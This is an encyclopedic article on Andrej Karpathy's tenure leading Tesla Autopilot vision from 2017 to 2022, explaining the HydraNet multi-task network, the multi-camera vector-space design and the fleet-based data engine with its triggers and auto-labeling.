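# Andrej Karpathy at Tesla, 2017–2022: the Autopilot data engine and HydraNets

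## Autopilot in 2017 and the job Karpathy took

Andrej Karpathy is a computer scientist who led the computer vision team for Tesla Autopilot, the driver-assistance system in Tesla's cars, from June 2017 until he resigned in July 2022. Computer vision is the part of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images. When he resigned, Fortune (2022) called him the public face of the company's self-driving program. His team's best-known work is the HydraNet, a single neural network that performs many driving tasks at once, and the data engine, a routine that uses customers' cars to find rare road scenes and turns those scenes into training data. Both address problems that Tesla already had when he arrived.

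Karpathy was 30 when he joined, which Quartz's *Elon Musk has poached a top mind in AI research* described as extraordinarily young for a director. He had spent his career in research. His website dates his Stanford doctorate to 2011–2015, under Fei-Fei Li, whose large collection of labeled photographs, ImageNet, had helped produce a breakthrough in machine vision. He designed Stanford's first course on deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), and its enrollment grew from 150 students in 2015 to 750 in 2017. He was also a founding member of OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory with funding from Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. At Stanford he learned first-hand how hard it is to label pictures correctly, which was relevant to his later work. He competed against an early network at sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, and recalls that it took custom tools and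 a lot of study of dog breeds.

### What Autopilot could do

In mid-2017 Autopilot's main functions were keeping a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. Tesla's *Form 10-K* (2016), its annual report to US securities regulators, also listed lane changes, automated parking and Summon, which moves a parked car on command. It stated that the driver remained responsible for controlling the vehicle. NHTSA (2018), the US road-safety regulator, described the first version of Autopilot as a system for limited-access highways with prominent lane markings.

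In a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, a Tesla with Autopilot engaged hit a truck that was crossing the highway. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and to errors by the car's driver. The Center for Auto Safety's *Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards* reprinted the agency's findings, which also state that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path and could not do so.

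The Williston car had the first generation of Autopilot hardware, which relied on an outside supplier, Mobileye, for its vision. In October 2016 Tesla switched to a second generation with its own vision software. According to the announcement, reprinted in full in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016), every new car would have eight cameras, twelve ultrasonic sensors, a forward radar and a computer with more than 40 times the power of the old one. Tesla called this sufficient for full self-driving at a safety level well above a human driver's. It also warned that the new cars would temporarily lack some features of the old ones, including automatic emergency braking and lane holding.

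Tesla's software for its new Autopilot hardware caught up with the old system at about the time Karpathy arrived. Chris Lattner, who ran Autopilot software from January 30 to June 20, 2017, wrote in his résumé, *Work History* (2017), that the first release for the new hardware had few features and a highway limit of 45 miles per hour. By June, after seven major releases, he judged it to be effectively level with the old system and in some ways smoother. Lattner was assessing his own work, and some customers were less satisfied. In April 2017, owners who had paid an extra $5,000 for "Enhanced Autopilot" sued, claiming that the car behaved "as if a drunk driver is at the wheel", Courthouse News (2018) reported. Under the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2018), Tesla agreed to pay about $5.4 million while denying every allegation. It acknowledged publicly that the features had taken longer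 than it first expected.

Tesla's stated ambitions went far beyond this. In its third-quarter letter to shareholders, Tesla (2017) reported rapid progress toward a coast-to-coast drive with nobody touching the controls. Yet the news site Electrek reported that Tesla told California's regulators it had tested no cars in autonomous mode on the state's public roads that year. The filing doesn't cover private tracks or other states, and it uses California's legal definition of autonomous testing. Still, it is one of the few statements about the program from 2017 that Tesla was legally required to make.

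### How a network learns from labeled images

Of the eight cameras, three face forward and five cover the sides and rear. Each produces a grid of pixels many times a second, and each pixel is a few numbers for brightness and color. From these numbers, the vision software has to work out where a lane ends and how far away a truck is, read signs, and tell a red light from a green one. Radar measures distance and speed directly, but it can't help with signs or the color of traffic lights.

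A neural network does this with a long calculation that contains millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, people first collect images and give each a label *y*, the correct answer, such as a box around every car or a line along the edge of the lane. The network's output, *f(x, w)*, depends on the image *x* and the full set of weights *w*. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. A formula measures how far *f(x, w)* is from *y*. Backpropagation then calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower that error, and the training program adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds over the whole collection, the average error becomes small. Engineers then test the network on images not used in training, because a network can do well on familiar images and badly on new ones.

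This is supervised learning. Karpathy specialized in convolutional networks, or ConvNets, which suit images because they pass the same small filters over every part of the picture, so a pattern learned in one corner can be recognized in another. The method has two weaknesses that recur in driving. Networks perform poorly on scenes unlike anything in their training data, and they learn the wrong answers if the labels are wrong. In its annual report, Tesla described data feedback that let the system "continually learn", but this kind of learning happens on company servers, not in the car as it drives, and reaches the car as a software update.

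Engineers divide driving into perception, planning and control. Perception produces a description of the surroundings, such as a lane curving left with a van 40 meters ahead. Planning uses that description to decide what the car should do, and control turns the decision into steering and braking. Electronic Design, summarizing the Williston investigation, described Autopilot in these terms, with sensors building an internal model of nearby objects that the steering and cruise-control functions then used. Failing to detect a crossing truck is a perception fault. Better vision will not fix a planning fault, where the car detects the truck but keeps going.

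Supervised learning fits perception well because a person can usually look at a picture and write down the right answer. The right label for a merge into heavy traffic is much less clear, so some observers expected Karpathy to bring reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. MIT Technology Review's *Tesla's New AI Guru Could Help Its Cars Teach Themselves* (2017) suggested that his experience with it might matter more to Tesla than his work on vision, and gave the four-way stop as a case where the rules are hard to write. In a Reddit thread quoted in Business Insider India's *Tesla hired a top AI expert*, Karpathy himself expected "ConvNets trained with supervised learning, at scale, and deployed on an embedded system".

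The embedded system, the small computer inside the car, had limited computing power. Tesla told shareholders in late 2017 that the foundation of its vision network had been exceptionally difficult to get right because the network had to fit into far less computing power than is typical. This limit is one reason to let many tasks share a single network.

### The appointment and its scope

Tesla announced the hire on June 20, 2017, the day Lattner left. Karpathy became Director of AI and Autopilot Vision and reported directly to Musk. Press accounts disagree about whom he replaced. Teslarati's *Tesla's newest Autopilot Vision head* names Lattner, while Business Insider India names David Nistér, the vice president for Autopilot vision, who had left for the chipmaker Nvidia in March. Nistér is the more likely answer. Lattner had run all Autopilot software, and Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot* reports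 that Tesla confirmed this responsibility went to Jim Keller, a chip designer who already ran Autopilot hardware. Karpathy took over the vision work, which had been Nistér's field.

Karpathy's formal responsibilities widened ten months later, when Keller left in April 2018. A Tesla spokesperson told Electrek that Pete Bannon would lead Autopilot hardware and that Karpathy would have "overall responsibility for all Autopilot software" (*Tesla's VP of Autopilot and chip guru Jim Keller is leaving*). Taken literally, that includes planning and control, but Karpathy describes a narrower job on his website. He writes that he led the computer vision team, which handled all in-house data labeling, the training of networks and their deployment on Tesla's custom inference chip, a processor built to run trained networks. (Tesla was still developing that chip when Keller left; the cars of 2017 used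 an Nvidia computer.) The two accounts may describe different years, or the spokesperson may have described his formal role and Karpathy his daily work. Karpathy's account is the safer guide for crediting particular inventions, because a spokesperson's statement on the day of an executive's departure is weak evidence of who built what.

By the summer of 2017, Tesla already had an in-house vision network and a channel for collecting fleet data, and Karpathy's team deserves credit for what it built on them. In the résumé passages that Electrek reproduced, Lattner takes credit for a major rewrite of the vision network's architecture and for systems that collected images and video from tens of thousands of customers' cars. In July 2017, Electrek's *Tesla's fleet is like 'a large, distributed, mobile data center'* reported that video uploads from the new cameras had begun about two months earlier,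 before Karpathy joined. The headline quotes a remark that Karpathy posted online and later removed.

### "Software 2.0"

In November 2017, five months into the job, Karpathy published an essay titled "Software 2.0". It is about programming in general, but it is also the clearest statement of how he thought about the work at Tesla.

Software 1.0, in his terms, is ordinary code, the explicit instructions that a programmer writes line by line. In Software 2.0, the program is the set of weights, which people don't write and can't easily read. The lecture notes in Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019) explain the comparison. The space of all possible programs is too large to search, so the programmer chooses a network architecture, which limits the search to a small region with one program for every setting of the weights. This region is continuous. The weights can change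 by tiny amounts, so backpropagation can find a direction of improvement at each step. Ordinary code lacks this property, since changing one character usually breaks the program. In the notation above, the engineer supplies *f* and the pairs of *x* and *y*, and the search finds *w*.

The programmer's main remaining job is to choose the examples. In the abstract of a later talk, Tenstorrent's *Andrej Karpathy on Building the Software 2.0 Stack*, Karpathy describes developers moving from designing algorithms to curating "large, varied, and clean datasets". Varied data helps protect against unfamiliar scenes and clean data against wrong labels, the two weaknesses of supervised learning.

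Suppose a car follows an old lane line that a road crew has painted over but that still shows in low sun. In a hand-written program, an engineer would find the faulty rule and add an exception, perhaps to prefer the brighter of two lines, and would then discover roads where the exception does harm. A trained network has no rule like this to edit. The team can change the architecture, but that affects every other behavior too. The direct remedy is to gather many images of repainted roads, label the correct line in each and retrain the network. Another million pictures of clear highway would hardly help, because the network already handles those. Unusual scenes are harder to collect because any one driver rarely encounters them, but a large fleet does so every day. If Karpathy's account of programming is right, finding and labeling these scenes is the central engineering task, and the fleet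 is Tesla's main tool for it.

Warden (2017), in *Deep Learning is Eating Software*, agreed with the essay and went further, reporting that teams in many fields were replacing whole stacks of older software with one learned model. Skeptics, whose case Analytics India Magazine set out, called "Software 2.0" a marketing buzzword for neural networks and doubted that deep learning suits every business problem. That doubt is a reasonable objection to the essay as a forecast for all software, but a much weaker one for computer vision, where nobody has managed to write rules that reliably pick out a pedestrian from pixels. Karpathy's own example of Software 2.0, in a 2025 talk summarized in *Karpathy* (Trencseni, 2025), was Tesla's replacement of rules in C++, a conventional programming language, with vision networks.

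### The kinds of evidence

Nobody can find the mistakes in a Software 2.0 network by reading its millions of weights, as an expert can with ordinary code. The only way to know how good a network is, or whether a change improved it, is to measure it on test data. Outsiders could not do this for Autopilot because Tesla kept both the networks and the test data to itself.

Tesla published no benchmark scores (results on a test set that other groups could also use) for the systems Karpathy's team built. It also published no ablations, experiments in which researchers remove one component and measure how much worse the system performs. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how much of any improvement came from the shared network, better data or a faster chip.

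The technical record consists mostly of talks that Karpathy gave between 2018 and 2021. He went into detail and was often frank about difficulties, but he chose the examples, and some of his audiences were investors or potential recruits. Tesla's patents describe methods more precisely, but a patent does not prove that the method ever ran in a customer's car. Press reports are useful for dates and appointments, but often rely on company statements. Karpathy has spoken more freely about those years in later interviews, though from memory and with a stake in how they look. The material that Tesla did not control comes largely from regulators, crash investigators and courts. It covers how the cars behaved on the road and what the company promised its customers, but seldom describes how the networks worked.

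## HydraNets, one shared network for many driving tasks, 2017–2021

Tesla gave its fullest public account of the HydraNet at AI Day, a recruiting event streamed on August 19, 2021. Karpathy presented the vision system, Ashok Elluswamy presented planning, and other colleagues presented Dojo, Tesla's computer for training networks. In the event's transcript, *Tesla AI Day 2021* (2021), Karpathy describes the networks in roughly chronological order, starting with those of 2017.

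### From one image to many predictions

The early network processed one image at a time. Each image was 1280 by 960 pixels, and each camera delivered roughly 36 images a second.

An image first passes through the backbone, the shared part of the network, which turns pixels into features, the numbers the network computes to describe what an image contains. Tesla's backbone was a residual network, a chain of blocks that each compute a correction *F(x)* to their input *x* and output *x + F(x)*. A block can leave its input almost unchanged, which makes long chains easier to train. Karpathy said that Tesla used RegNets, a family of residual networks in many sizes, because they make it easy to trade speed against accuracy. In the tests in *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020), which introduced RegNets, one RegNet took 57 milliseconds and misclassified 33.6 percent of images, and a larger one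 took 137 milliseconds and misclassified 32.0 percent.

The backbone produces several grids of features. The finest grid has many positions with few numbers at each, and it captures small details. The coarsest has few positions with many numbers at each, and every position draws on most of the image. A component called a BiFPN then passes information between the grids in both directions. In Karpathy's example, a small patch might be a car, and the coarse grid can show that the patch lies at the vanishing point of a highway, which makes a car more likely.

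The combined features go to the heads, smaller networks that each perform one task. The head for detecting cars covers the image with a grid of positions. At each position, one output indicates whether a car is there, and others give its location, width, height and type. Other heads use the same features to find traffic lights, lane lines, stop signs, curbs, trash cans and cones. Tesla named the design after the Hydra, the many-headed serpent of Greek myth.

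This exact network can't date from 2017, because *EfficientDet* (Tan, Pang and Le, 2019) introduced the BiFPN in November 2019 and the RegNet paper appeared in March 2020. Karpathy was probably showing the early layout after his team had replaced parts of it. *Tesla Autopilot Technology Architecture Interpretation* (EatElephant, 2021), a pseudonymous summary of his earlier talks, describes a backbone resembling ResNet-50, an older residual network. Tesla didn't invent the general layout. *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* reviews an extensive literature on training one network for several tasks, where shared layers with separate outputs are a standard design.

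### What sharing saves

The clearest benefit is speed. Suppose a car runs *N* tasks, a backbone takes time *B* and each head takes time *H*. Separate networks take *N(B + H)* in total. A shared backbone runs once, so the total falls to *B + NH*, a saving of *(N − 1)B*.

If, hypothetically, the backbone took 10 milliseconds and each of eight heads took 1 millisecond, eight separate networks would need 8 × (10 + 1) = 88 milliseconds, and the shared network would need 10 + 8 = 18. At 36 images a second, a new image arrives about every 28 milliseconds, so only the shared network would keep up with one camera. With eight cameras, the computer would have to process several images in parallel or run a much faster network. A hundred heads would take 100 milliseconds on top of the backbone's 10, so engineers have to keep the heads small.

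Karpathy also said that the layout lets engineers work on each task separately. They can add traffic-light data or redesign the traffic-light head without affecting lane detection, so they don't have to retest every task. This is true only while the backbone stays fixed. If the new data changes the backbone's weights, every head receives different features.

Tesla's team occasionally trained the whole network together, then ran the training images through the backbone and saved the resulting features to disk. For some time afterward, engineers trained only the heads, using the saved features as input. This skipped the backbone's calculations, usually the largest part of the computation, and let them change one task without affecting the others. But a head couldn't recover details that the backbone had discarded, so improving a task that depended on those details had to wait for the next joint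 run, when all the tasks would affect one another again.

### How tasks compete

Karpathy discussed joint training in a workshop talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning on June 15, 2019 (ICML, *Multi-Task Learning in the Wilderness*, 2019). The more detailed written accounts are second-hand. *Weekend Lectures* (2020) consists of a viewer's brief notes on a talk about the subject, and EatElephant's article combines material from several talks with the writer's own interpretation.

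In joint training, each task *i* has its own loss, *Lᵢ*, a measure of its error. The program minimizes a weighted sum:

*L(w) = λ₁L₁(w) + λ₂L₂(w) + … + λₙLₙ(w)*

Here *w* is again the full set of network weights, and engineers choose each task weight *λ*. The tasks can conflict because every head depends on the same backbone. Suppose a small increase in one backbone weight would cut the lane error by 2 units and raise the sign error by 1. If both tasks have a task weight of 1, the sum falls, so the program increases the backbone weight and sign detection gets worse. If engineers give signs a task weight of 3, the increase would raise the sum, so the program decreases the backbone weight and lane detection gets worse.

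A larger network could keep more separate features for each task, but Tesla's had to be small enough to run on the car's computer. Tasks that share a network can perform worse as a result, which Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020) call negative transfer in *When Multi-Task Learning Works*. They report that it often occurs when the tasks' data differ in kind.

Choosing the task weights is hard partly because losses come in different units. Measuring a distance error in centimeters instead of meters makes the number 100 times larger, which has the same effect as multiplying the task's weight by 100. Engineers also have to consider which tasks matter most for safety, which are difficult and which have unreliable labels. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, found that performance depends strongly on these weights and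 that tuning them by hand is slow and takes a lot of computation.

The viewer mentions a large grid search in the notes, which means training the network with many combinations of task weights and keeping the best. The example seems to have been a published network with only two tasks. Trying ten settings for the balance between two tasks takes ten training runs, but trying ten for each of six independent weights would take a million. Researchers have proposed ways to set the weights automatically, including one by Kendall and colleagues, but according to EatElephant these become impractical with hundreds of tasks. Tesla's engineers instead fixed the weights after careful thought and rarely changed them.

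Sharing one network required some discipline from the team. An engineer could improve one task's results at the expense of colleagues' tasks by raising its weight, rescaling its loss or training the network on more of its examples. EatElephant lists a ban on such shortcuts among the working rules from Karpathy's talks. Another rule discouraged repeatedly fine-tuning the same network, because nobody could reproduce the result of a long, unrecorded series of adjustments.

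Training for too long causes a different problem, because a network eventually starts to memorize its examples. Engineers normally stop when the error on held-out images reaches its minimum, but in a HydraNet, a task with little data may reach that point while lane detection is still improving. According to EatElephant, the team gave rare or noisy tasks smaller heads and adjusted the task weights until the tasks reached their minimum error at roughly the same time. Engineers also repeated rare examples within a task, such as yellow traffic lights, which make up a tiny share of ordinary footage.

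It may be better to divide tasks among several networks than to put them all in one. The viewer's notes list a paper on this question among Karpathy's references. According to its ICML (2020) abstract, dividing the tasks gave better accuracy in less time than either one large shared network or a separate network for each task. Tesla chose its groupings partly by judgment. EatElephant reports that lane lines and drivable space shared many low-level features, while traffic lights and moving objects shared few. Some tasks were useful only in training. The team might train part of a network on five tasks to improve its features, then use only three of those tasks in the car.

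Tesla's *AI & Robotics* page says that a full build of the system involves 48 networks, takes 70,000 GPU hours to train and produces 1,000 distinct predictions at each time step. A machine with eight GPUs, which are processors well suited to training networks, would need about a year. Morris, in *Tesla's Andrej Karpathy Discusses Autopilot, Full Self-Driving, PyTorch*, reports that Karpathy gave the same figures in a late-2019 talk on PyTorch, the software Tesla used for training. Tesla was counting blocks of output numbers, and a single head can produce several, so the 1,000 predictions are not 1,000 tasks, although EatElephant treats them that way.

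### Smart Summon and the occupancy tracker

The per-camera HydraNet worked well enough for highway driving. Karpathy said it first fell short with Smart Summon, a feature released in autumn 2019 that drives a car across a parking lot to its owner. At the 2019 workshop, he said of Summon, "It's the best … when it works" (Morris, 2019, *Tesla's Andrej Karpathy Talks Neural Networks & Tesla Autopilot*). Customers soon used Smart Summon more than 500,000 times, though that figure doesn't measure how often the car arrived without trouble.

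To cross a parking lot, the car needs a map of the curbs around it. The HydraNet marked curbs in each camera's image, so Tesla's engineers wrote a C++ program, the occupancy tracker, to project those marks onto the ground and join them across cameras and over time. Karpathy said that tuning the program's many settings by hand was extremely complicated.

The projection itself requires a very accurate distance for every pixel, which better tuning could not have provided. If a camera sits at height *h* above flat ground and sees a curb at an angle *θ* below the horizontal, the curb is *h / tan θ* away. With the camera 1.4 meters up, an error of half a degree moves a curb 5 meters away by less than 20 centimeters, but moves one 20 meters away by two to three meters, enough to put it in the middle of the car's path. A slight slope in the pavement can cause an error of this size. Karpathy showed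 curbs and lines that looked excellent in the images but were unusable once projected.

Projection also can't recover a curb hidden behind a parked car, because no pixel shows it. Large vehicles were also a problem. Karpathy gave the example of one that stretched across the views of five of the eight cameras. The network estimated the vehicle's size and position separately from each partial view, and software then had to reconcile five poor estimates.

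Tesla decided to feed the images from all the cameras into one network that would produce the map directly. The output, which the company calls vector space, is a three-dimensional description of the lanes, curbs, vehicles and other things around the car, and the planning software uses it. The change was under way well before AI Day. In the 2019 PyTorch talk, Karpathy showed a network that combined three cameras and predicted the layout of a parking lot from above. The new approach also required labels in vector space, which the team had to find new ways to produce.

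### The vision network of 2021

The network that Karpathy presented at AI Day starts by correcting the images. Camera angles vary slightly from car to car, so the same pixel corresponds to a different direction in each one. A rectification layer uses the car's measured camera positions to redraw each image as a standard virtual camera would have captured it. Karpathy illustrated the effect by averaging images from many cars' rear-facing side cameras. The average was blurry before the correction, but the car's mirror looked sharp afterward. Each corrected image then goes through a RegNet and a BiFPN, as before.

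The next step moves the features from the eight images into one grid seen from above. A fixed formula would have the same weakness as the occupancy tracker, since the right pixel for a point on the ground depends on the slope of the road and on whatever blocks the view. Tesla used a transformer, a type of network that learns which pieces of its input to combine. The network computes a list of numbers called a query, *q*, for each cell of the overhead grid, based on the cell's position. For each piece of each image, it computes a key, *k*, which describes the piece, and a value, *v*, which holds the information to pass on. In the standard version of the calculation, cell *i* receives

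*zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)*

The product *qᵢ · kⱼ* is large when the query matches the key, *d* is the length of each list, and softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. If a van blocks one camera's view of a spot, the network can learn to give a larger share to image pieces with better evidence. Karpathy called the operation self-attention, though researchers usually call it cross-attention when the queries and keys come from different places, as they do here. He said a single block was enough for much of the task.

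The online notes *Tesla Perception Stack & Its Research Lineage* connect Tesla's design to earlier published work, including DETR, a 2020 object detector in which queries also attend to image features. After AI Day, academic groups published similar systems that outsiders could examine. BEVFormer, from 2022, uses a grid of overhead queries that attend to images from several cameras and to the grid from the previous moment, and it reports results on a public driving dataset. Such results make Tesla's account more credible, but they don't show how accurate Tesla's own network was.

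Up to this point the network treats each moment separately, so it can't measure speed or keep track of a car hidden by a passing truck. Tesla therefore stored recent features in queues, along with the car's own speed and acceleration. One queue adds an entry at regular intervals, for which Karpathy gave 27 milliseconds as an example. This helps with objects that briefly disappear from view, but 100 entries would cover only 2.7 seconds, so a car waiting at a red light would soon lose the lane arrows it had passed on the way in. A second queue adds an entry each time the car travels a fixed distance, so the arrows remain available while the car is stopped.

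A video module then combines the stored features. The team tried several designs, and Karpathy spent the most time on one he liked, the spatial recurrent network. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one moment to the next. Here the state is a flat grid that represents the ground, and the network uses the car's motion to track its position on the grid. It updates only the cells that are nearby and in view, so when a passing vehicle blocks part of the road, it can leave those cells unchanged until the view clears. After training, some of the numbers in the grid tracked lane centers, road edges and painted lines, although no engineer had assigned them those roles. Karpathy suggested that several trips through the same place could together build something like a detailed map.

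The final stage is still a set of heads, so the HydraNet remained as the output end of a much larger network. Karpathy supported the new design with video comparisons. The multi-camera network placed large vehicles more steadily as they passed from one camera's view to the next, and he called the improvement in the curb map "night and day". With the video module, the network still included two cars in its output while another vehicle briefly hid them. In a clip from Tesla's project to remove radar from its cars, the estimated speeds nearly matched the radar's. These comparisons show the kinds of error the changes were meant to fix, but without error rates they can't establish how often the new network still failed.

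Karpathy also named weaknesses that the team was working on. The network processed each image separately and combined information across cameras and time only at a late stage. Combining it earlier might preserve details that help with depth and motion, and he mentioned optical flow, which tracks how pixels move between frames, as one possible approach. The network also produced dense grids covering the whole area, and the car's computer then had to extract lanes and edges from them under strict time limits. The team was looking for ways to predict the road's structure directly, perhaps point by point, to avoid this step.

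## The data engine, from rare road scenes to training data, 2018–2021

To train its vector-space network, Tesla needed millions of labeled examples, including scenes that its customers' cars rarely record. The data engine is the company's method for collecting these examples. The team deploys a network, looks for its mistakes, collects similar scenes from the fleet, labels them and trains the network again.

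Karpathy described an early version of the data engine to investors in April 2019, at an event covered in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019). By that summer the method had that name, and Morris quotes him as saying, "You spin this data engine loop over and over."

### One turn of the loop

Engineers first install a new network in customers' cars in shadow mode, where it processes camera images but doesn't control the car. They compare its output with the older network's output, the radar and the driver's behavior, according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021), a report on Karpathy's June 2021 talk at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. If the network detects a clear road but the driver brakes hard, the network may have missed something, or the driver may have braked for a missed exit, so a disagreement is only a reason to look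 more closely. Shadow mode also can't show how other drivers would have reacted to the new network's decisions, which matters more for planning than for perception.

Once the engineers know what kind of scene causes trouble, they write a trigger, a rule or small classifier that runs in the car and selects scenes to upload. Cars in the fleet send back matching scenes, and labelers add the correct answers. According to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR '21*, the team also turns wrong predictions into unit tests, fixed cases for checking later versions. These tests matter because a fix for one scene can undo the fix for another. The team then retrains the network and returns it to the fleet in shadow mode. By AI Day, Tesla was running more than a million evaluations a week on changes to its code, using over 3,000 of the computers it puts in its cars.

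Karpathy's best-known example is the stop sign, from a talk in February 2020. Stop signs are harder to recognize than they look because construction workers wave them, school buses carry them and branches grow over them. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, a short account of the talk, describes signs partly hidden by leaves. Engineers noticed that the boxes the network drew around them flickered. A real sign doesn't vanish and return several times a second, so the flicker revealed an error before anyone had labeled the images. The team trained a detector on the hidden signs already in its collection, sent it to the fleet and received tens of thousands of similar images to train on. That figure indicates how quickly Tesla could gather a rare kind of image, but not how many hidden signs the cars still missed afterward.

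Karpathy wanted the loop to run with as little help as possible, an aim he called "Operation Vacation". According to Electrek, he said in his 2019 PyTorch talk that if the team automated most of the training work, it could almost sit back while new data from the fleet improved the networks. Two years later, people still had to decide what to look for. When asked at CVPR whether software could create the triggers, Karpathy replied that general triggers would not represent the network's real errors. He said that a person has to realize that driving into or out of a tunnel might be difficult, and that it was not clear how to automate that.

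### How a trigger works

The most precise description of a trigger is in *System and method for obtaining training data* (Karpathy, 2025), a patent that names Karpathy as sole inventor. It addresses the problem that Tesla may want thousands of pictures of tires lying in the road but has only a few and can't upload everything its cars see. The solution is to sort the images in the car before uploading any, as Electrek's *Tesla files patent for sourcing self-driving training data from its fleet* explained when the application became public.

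Engineers begin with a small set of seed examples, for which the patent gives figures of 100, 500 and 1,000. They pass these images through the driving network and take the features from one of its intermediate layers. They then train a small classifier to give a high score to features from images with a tire and a low score to the others. In its simplest form, the score is a weighted sum:

*s = u · h(x) + b*

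Here *h(x)* is the list of features for image *x*, *u* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. If *s* is above a chosen threshold, the car keeps the image for upload. Such a small set of examples can be enough because the driving network has already learned to extract shapes and textures from pixels, so training only has to find *u* and *b*. The trigger also adds little work for the car's computer, which already calculates *h(x)* to drive. Engineers can try several layers and keep the one that gives the best accuracy on held-out images. To find something small, such as a shopping cart, the car can apply the trigger at many positions in the image.

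A high score alone may not lead to an upload. In one example from the patent, a trigger collects data at most once every 30 minutes, and only after 20 minutes of driving, which prevents a car in slow traffic from sending hundreds of pictures of the same tunnel. Other conditions can restrict collection to dawn and dusk, to certain places, or to moments after a driver switches off the automated system.

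Triggers are separate from the core driving software, so Tesla could send out new ones much more often than it updated that software. In the patent's example, a trigger for cobblestone roads starts returning images within minutes. A car might store 50 to 100 triggers and run 20 to 40 of them at a time.

The trigger depends on the driving network that needs improvement. If that network's features are nearly the same for a tire and a dark patch of asphalt, the trigger can't distinguish them either. The patent partly addresses this by letting the server request images from other nearby cars, whatever the score, once enough cars have reported something at one location.

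The European Patent Office granted the patent on May 28, 2025, nearly three years after Karpathy left Tesla. In April 2026, IPAuthor's *System and method for obtaining training data* (2026) listed the American application as under rejection in its seventh round of examination. The US patent office granted it on November 10, 2026. The first American claim, reproduced in Nebula's *Tesla patents system to pick which car sensor data helps train*, covers a more specific method than the one above. The car first checks whether the intermediate features show that the driving network can't make a particular classification, and only if they do does it run the trigger, which must also be a neural network.

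Karpathy's stop-sign talk is better evidence than either patent grant that Tesla used something similar, because he described training a detector on a few images and sending it to customers' cars. The talk doesn't establish whether the detector used intermediate features or followed the limits in the patent.

### Why people have to check the uploads

Even a good trigger sends back mostly wrong images when the target is rare. Suppose the fleet checks 10 million frames and 100 of them show a ladder in the road. If the trigger detects 80 percent of the ladders and gives a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the other frames, the cars upload 80 pictures of ladders and about 10,000 pictures of other things (9,999,900 × 0.001). Fewer than one upload in a hundred is useful, so someone has to go through them.

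A higher threshold reduces this work but misses more ladders. If it cut false alarms to 0.01 percent and detection to 50 percent, reviewers would see only about 1,000 wrong images, but the team would lose another 30 ladders. Those ladders would tend to look the least like the seed examples, and they may be the ones that would help the network most. The method in the patent allows the false alarms, and people quickly discard them. Some can still be useful in training as examples of what a ladder is not.

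### From outlines to vector space

When Karpathy arrived, an outside contractor did much of Tesla's labeling. A Reuters investigation, reprinted in The National as *Tesla workers shared sensitive images and videos from customer cars* (2023), identified the contractor as Samasource, a San Francisco nonprofit with an office in Nairobi. A person familiar with the work told Reuters that Samasource had about 400 people working for Tesla in 2016, up from about 20 at first. One former Tesla employee recalled fire hydrants labeled as pedestrians. Samasource, now called Sama, declined to comment.

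Karpathy gave a similar reason for the change at AI Day, saying the contractor was slow and the quality "not amazing". Tesla built its own labeling organization of more than 1,000 people, who worked closely with the engineers. The company also wrote the labeling software and tracked the speed and quality of each person's work. This account comes from Tesla, although the former employee's recollection supports the complaint about quality.

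After Tesla brought the work in-house, the volume of images was still a problem. At first, labelers drew outlines and lines on individual images. A 45-second recording from eight cameras at 36 images a second contains 12,960 images, and the same curb may appear in thousands of them. Tesla therefore moved to labeling in vector space. Software reconstructs the ground and nearby objects in three dimensions, the labeler marks the curb once in that model, and the software projects the mark into every image where the curb should appear. Karpathy said this greatly increased output but was still too slow, so the team automated more of the work. In his view, people are better at identifying things, and computers are better at geometry and tracking.

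### Labels made with hindsight

Elluswamy explained the next stage, auto-labeling, at AI Day. It starts with a clip, a recording of 45 seconds to a minute that combines video with motion and location data. Clips come from customers' cars or Tesla's own engineering cars, as CleanTechnica's *How Tesla's Autopilot Team Refines An Unfathomable Amount Of Data* (2021) also reported. On Tesla's servers, large networks estimate depth, outline objects and match points between images. These networks can be far too slow to use in a car because labeling doesn't have to happen in real time.

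To label the road, another network learns a model of that place. For any ground position *(x, y)*, it predicts a height *z* and whether the point belongs to a curb, a lane line or something else. The software projects the resulting 3D point into the camera images. If the model puts a curb where the images show plain asphalt, the software adjusts the model. It repeats this for millions of points until the model matches the images from all the cameras throughout the clip. Elluswamy showed a reconstruction that combined 16 trips through one location, using road edges and lane lines to align them. People could then correct the result. He said that the reconstructions were for labeling the clips, and that Tesla did not have to maintain them as maps.

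The greatest advantage of working offline is that the software can use later frames. Suppose a car in front is traveling at 20 meters per second and braking at 6 meters per second squared. A simple calculation in the moving Tesla can compare the other car's position now with its position half a second ago. This gives the average speed over that half second, which is 1.5 meters per second above the current speed. Offline, the software can compare the positions half a second before and half a second after, which cancels the error if the braking is steady. Later frames also help when objects are temporarily hidden. If a pedestrian walks behind a van and emerges on the other side, the software can join the two tracks and label the pedestrian as present the whole time. The car's network then learns to make the same predictions without the later frames.

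Tesla had been working on this idea since at least February 1, 2019, when it applied for a patent with Karpathy among the five inventors. *Generating ground truth for machine learning from time series elements* (Elluswamy, Bauch and colleagues, 2021) describes using a group of moments to help label a single moment. A later Tesla patent, filed in August 2022 and granted in November 2026, is more explicit. According to Nebula's *Tesla patents method to improve car camera training data using later images*, its first claim covers using labels from later images to fill in values that were uncertain in earlier ones.

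Hindsight can't correct every label. If the large networks mistake a shadow for a curb in every frame, the reconstruction will be consistent but wrong. A human reviewer can help if they notice the mistake.

### Simulation

Some scenes are too rare for even a large fleet to capture. Elluswamy's example was a couple running along a highway with their dog. Others are easy to film but hard to label, such as a crossing with hundreds of pedestrians who keep hiding one another. A simulator places every object in the scene, so it can generate the correct labels without human labeling. It can also show what would happen if the car made a different decision, which a recording can't.

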